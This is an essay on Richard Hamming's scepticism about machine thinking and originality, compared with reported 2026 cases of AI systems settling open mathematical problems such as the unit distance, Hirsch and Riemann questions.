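Hamming had seen AI researchers promise too much. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They also started the General Problem Solver, a program that was supposed to solve problems in any area using about five general rules and the details of that area. It did not work very well, so researchers later proposed 50 rules, then 500, and Hamming had heard of systems with 5,000 or even 50,000.

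By then many of these programs were expert systems, which programmers built by asking experts for their rules and coding the answers. Hamming says the approach succeeded spectacularly in some fields and failed in others that looked similar, and nobody could predict which would happen. He saw two problems with it. First, he thought famous experts in many fields, especially medicine, did little better than beginners. Second, experts can report only the conscious part of what they do, and they are also guided, without noticing, by patterns they spent about ten years picking up. He took this as support for his suspicion that some knowledge cannot be put into words at all.

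These complaints partly conflict. If experts are hardly better than beginners, a program loses little by lacking their unspoken knowledge. The second complaint is more serious, but it applies only to programs built from stated rules. Nobody gave Samuel's program the right weights or needed to put them into words. Hamming doesn't make this connection, although both examples are in chapter 6. He does mention an argument that neural networks built as physical devices, rather than simulated on a digital computer, might do what no digital computer can, but he leaves the question undecided.

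Hamming thought it was only a matter of time before a chess program beat the world champion, but he expected it to win "by volume of computations" rather than by insight. Programs were examining millions of positions a second, while human players reported looking at 50 to 100 before a move. He complained that researchers had taken up games to study human thought and had ended up only trying to win. But he also admitted that nobody knows what the mind does during a game, or what "insight" means. If Poincaré was right that the unconscious mind tries out large numbers of useless combinations, people may depend on volume more than they realise.

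### Degree, size and urea

Hamming had several reasons for keeping an open mind despite these doubts. Every night for a year, he went to bed wondering what the smallest program was that he would believe could think. Neither half of such a program could think alone. He recommended this kind of persistent attention for creative problems, but here it produced no answer, so he decided that the question was wrong and that thinking might be a matter of degree. He seems to have viewed originality similarly, since he says in chapter 8 that the triangle proof showed perhaps as much originality as the reader ever had.

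He also considered whether thinking might be an effect of size. Single molecules have no friction between them, he said, but large objects do, because of how their parts are organised. Thinking might appear in the same way when enough unthinking parts work together. Hamming was not convinced. He thought the difficulty lay more in writing the program than in building a big enough machine, but he said nobody could flatly deny the possibility without knowing what thinking was.

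The third reason comes from the history of chemistry, where chemists long believed that only living things could make organic compounds. Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory in 1828 (Hamming says around 1823), yet Hamming says most chemists still held the old belief in 1850. Most now think they could in principle make any compound the body can, although they can never prove it. Hamming calls this the opposite extreme, so he is not simply telling his students that the sceptics about machines will be proved wrong. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who assumes that a special ingredient separates people from machines. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular program is original, because there is no test for originality like the one chemists could use to confirm that Wöhler's urea was the same substance as the body's.

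### Working together, and no verdict

Hamming was more interested in what people and machines could do together than in which would win. He describes a program for planning chemical syntheses that gave the possible routes with their costs, times and yields, while a person chose which to explore. Algebra programs also needed human guidance, partly because "simplify" has no fixed meaning. Someone about to integrate an expression may want it in small pieces, and someone with another purpose may want it combined. The program could do either, but a person had to know what the result was for. In chapter 8 he complains that people cling to their supposed superiority instead of looking for places where machines would improve matters. He says people are superior in some areas, but seldom in the ones they think of first.

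Hamming did not decide whether machines can think or be original. At the end of chapter 7 he says he can't estimate the limits of AI as he had for hardware and software, because "We simply do not know what we are talking about". He thought nobody had defined the words, and he saw little prospect that anyone soon would. Chapter 8 mostly lists considerations on both sides, including warnings that programmers' failure so far may only mean that programmers are stupid, and that belief in thinking machines may only be wishful. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Hamming (1995) told students to pause and discuss the question with themselves. In the book he says their conclusion is none of his business, as long as they have good reasons, and that the surer they are of one side, the more they should probably argue the other.

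## How AI research of 2025 and 2026 compares with Hamming's account

The geometry program that impressed Hamming found a proof that Pappus had known. In 2026 AI systems settled problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, so critics can't dismiss these results as already known. They can still question who did the difficult part, and the answer differs from case to case.

### Problems that people had already posed

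On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best choice when every constraint is a linear inequality. The allowed choices form a shape with flat sides, and the simplex method looks for the best one by moving from corner to corner along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest route between two corners never needs more edges than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, which has six sides and three dimensions, this limit is three edges, the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a shape that broke the limit by 5% in 2010, so mathematicians asked whether some polynomial limit holds instead, and OpenAI's model proved that none does.

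The other result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Earlier efficient methods could need more steps when the numbers were longer.

People had posed both problems and worked on them for years. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration on the Hirsch question in 2010, and another on a different problem in 2015 and 2016. OpenAI's releases that day settled both. Huiberts believed the Hirsch result without reading the proof because it had passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. But Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not said what it asked the model to do or how much people steered it.

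Huiberts sees little practical use in the disproof, since real software doesn't follow the textbook simplex method exactly. For example, it often shifts the constraints slightly, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. Within days, a person had found some of the value in the machine's theorem, because Huiberts combined it with her earlier result and concluded that the shifts provably help.

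Another result from 2026 is short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that a polynomial map must be reversible if it changes volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that takes (x, y, z) to three new coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

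Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a map whose determinant, which measures the change in volume, is always −2. Yet the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. In the post, which appears in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked one friend for asking about the conjecture and another, the Claude model Fable, for doing the work.

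### How a model disproved Erdős's conjecture

We can learn little from this about how the models found their answers. The unit distance problem is better documented. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved his conjectured answer in May 2026. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplify the proof and give the reactions of nine mathematicians, some of whom had read the model's written reasoning.

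Erdős used a square grid. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², every point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid makes that distance 1. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give each point more partners, but they are larger and need a larger grid. The best compromise gives n points slightly more than n pairs at distance 1, though fewer than n<sup>1+ε</sup> for any fixed positive ε once n is large enough. Erdős thought no arrangement could beat n<sup>1+ε</sup> for a fixed positive ε, but the model found arrangements that do.

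The construction generalises his grid:

1. Treat the grid points as complex numbers a + bi, with a and b whole. These are the integers of a number field, a system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions.
2. Replace that field with a sequence of ever larger ones. The integers of a field of degree 2f form a lattice, a regular pattern of points, with f complex coordinates each.
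3. Choose fields in which a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into many factors. Combining these factors in different ways produces many numbers of size 1. In suitable fields they have size 1 in every coordinate, so adding one moves a lattice point by exactly one unit in each.
4. Take the lattice points in a bounded region and keep one coordinate of each. A complex coordinate is a point in the plane, and the unit steps are still unit steps.

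The number of points is at most A<sup>f</sup>, and twice the number of unit pairs is at least B<sup>f</sup>, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. Twice the number of pairs is therefore at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A. As f grows, the number of points increases, but the power stays fixed at a value greater than 1. In the mathematicians' simplified version, it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

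The model's decisive step was to keep the size of the numbers bounded and let the field grow. The natural generalisation instead picks one field and takes larger and larger numbers in it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so it gives no reason to think the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

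This looks like the kind of reframing Hamming recommended, and it joined two subjects. How distant they were again depends on who is judging. Arul Shankar says that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in parts of number theory. The towers of fields that the proof needs date from the 1960s. Hendrik Lenstra used them in the 1980s to construct codes, and Hamming helped to found the branch of mathematics that studies such codes.

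Shankar reports that the model also searched quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly looking for a counterexample although experts believed the conjecture, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed to do the same: plenty of time, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in using other number fields, and enough knowledge of class field theory to see that existing results would finish the job.

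The nine differ over how much originality this took. Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His first two hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction, and he suspects that the whole set is fairly short. He admits that the first hint is more useful than it looks, since he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

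Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts could have found the counterexample a month earlier if someone had assembled them and they had spent as long looking for it as they later spent on the model's proof. Nobody can test that, and as she says, there was no particular reason for anyone to try. Her argument makes the technical work look easier, but it also implies that much of the achievement was deciding where to look, which the model did without help. People chose the problem, checked the proof, improved the writing and found simplifications, including Sawin's idea of using a single prime.

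### Old methods in new places

Like the unit distance proof, other AI results have relied on known ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis says that all of them, except some well-understood ones, have real part ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the model found hidden connections between old concepts, whereas mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

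In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new devices in 38 groups of results from the same release. Some seemed to have no precedent, including one in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The results often applied an established method in an unfamiliar setting, such as using a 2009 theorem about circuits to address a question in number theory. Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to the greatest in modern mathematics. These judgments are provisional because AI systems did the initial reading and the literature searches were uneven. Xie also chose the 38 groups for their fame.

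If the pattern holds, it closely fits Hamming's working description of creativity. Models are trained on text from far more fields than any mathematician has read in, so they have more to combine. Hamming worried that people know useful facts but fail to recall them at the right moment, and he built his hooks for recalling them one at a time. If a model can try hundreds of associations, each one does not have to be as good.

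The same breadth of reading makes it hard to tell whether a model has reinvented an idea or recalled it. Wood notes that the unit distance paper left out closely related earlier work. Mathematicians would assume that a human author had never seen that work, but a model has in some sense read everything. If the model was recalling an idea, that part of the proof was not new even in Boden's psychological sense.

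### False starts

The largest published record of failed attempts comes from another attack on the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes more than 600 initial ideas, about sixty subordinate agents and about 31 million tokens of mathematics (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). A log from Anthropic lists many approaches as "no-go" or as reproducing something known.

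The model raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line, where the real part is ½, from about 42% to more than 66%, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist, told Scientific American that he saw no way for these methods to prove the hypothesis itself. As with Hamming's automatic programming, a hard demand led to a useful answer to a different question. The non-mathematician chose the hypothesis as the goal, and the model found a different result that it could prove. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and looked for gaps, and Anthropic says that Claude and another employee produced a version for Lean to check.

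Saturation is easy for a machine that has no other tasks. Incubation has no obvious counterpart in these accounts, although starting a fresh agent may serve one of the same purposes, since the new agent has not spent hours on the approach that failed. The success rate is harder to determine. Wood warns that the unit distance result does not show how many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Hamming's reports of great scientists have the same problem, because people seldom write up their failures.

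### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Hamming's sequence ends with tidying up the result so that others can follow it. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

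Checking the proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. So the theorem is proved, but nobody can yet say whether the proof's central step joined distant ideas or reframed the problem. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

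De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, so a certificate alone misses the point. They are right that understanding is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. But "empty" is too strong, because mathematicians can now rely on the theorem while they look for a better explanation. Later readers likewise had to formulate Mendel's laws.

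Other results left much of this work to people. Henry Yuen, an expert on quantum computing, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that an AI-written proof dwells on routine setup and then introduces its main idea in passing, deep in the paper. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain another AI-assisted proof in four main steps and relate each to earlier work. They wrote this explanation with help from Anthropic's public models.

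### Learning what experts cannot say

Hamming doubted that programmers could capture expertise by asking experts for their rules, because experts can state only part of what they know. Modern language models learn from text instead. During training, a program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with what came next, and adjusts billions of numerical weights to reduce the error. Nobody has to state the rules, just as nobody told Samuel's checkers program its final weights. Further training can reward answers that pass a test, which lets a model improve on its examples. A model can pick up habits that experts never noticed in themselves if those habits leave traces in their proofs and papers, but it can't learn skills this way if they leave no trace in the data.

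The model may then be no better than the expert at describing what it does. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations while developing its own method of adding.

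This is a reason for some caution about the unit distance case, where Shankar relied on the model's written reasoning. Gowers says a lot of additional thought may go on behind each written step. Hamming gave his readers the same warning about his own story of the error-correcting codes.

### Who chooses the problem?

Daniel Litt says that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the most successful AI work has gone through whole lists of problems and solved some of them. On this view, people still supply the questions and decide which answers matter. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this, since the questions came from Erdős, Hirsch, Riemann and Alpöge's friend. But people normally call someone creative for solving a famous problem that others posed, so the models' reliance on human questions is a limit on what they have done,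 not a reason to deny them credit. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions soon.

Controlled experiments have tested one part of problem choice, proposing research projects. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts in language processing rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the model's earlier lead disappeared.

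The experiment supports Hamming's point that newness is easy to achieve, since the ideas looked most impressive before anyone had tried them. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do now, because the ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only a few topics that the researchers had set in advance.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which *The Free Press Journal* described in October 2026. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not have read the answer unless later text slipped into its training. They could also check part of the result against evidence available in 1911, because astronomers knew by then that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's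 theory predicts. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on.

Much would depend on the instructions. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and had used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. A system told to reconcile gravity with special relativity would start with his question and some of his best clues. Choosing that question from everything physicists were debating in 1911 would be a separate achievement, and the test would measure it only if the instructions didn't mention gravity.
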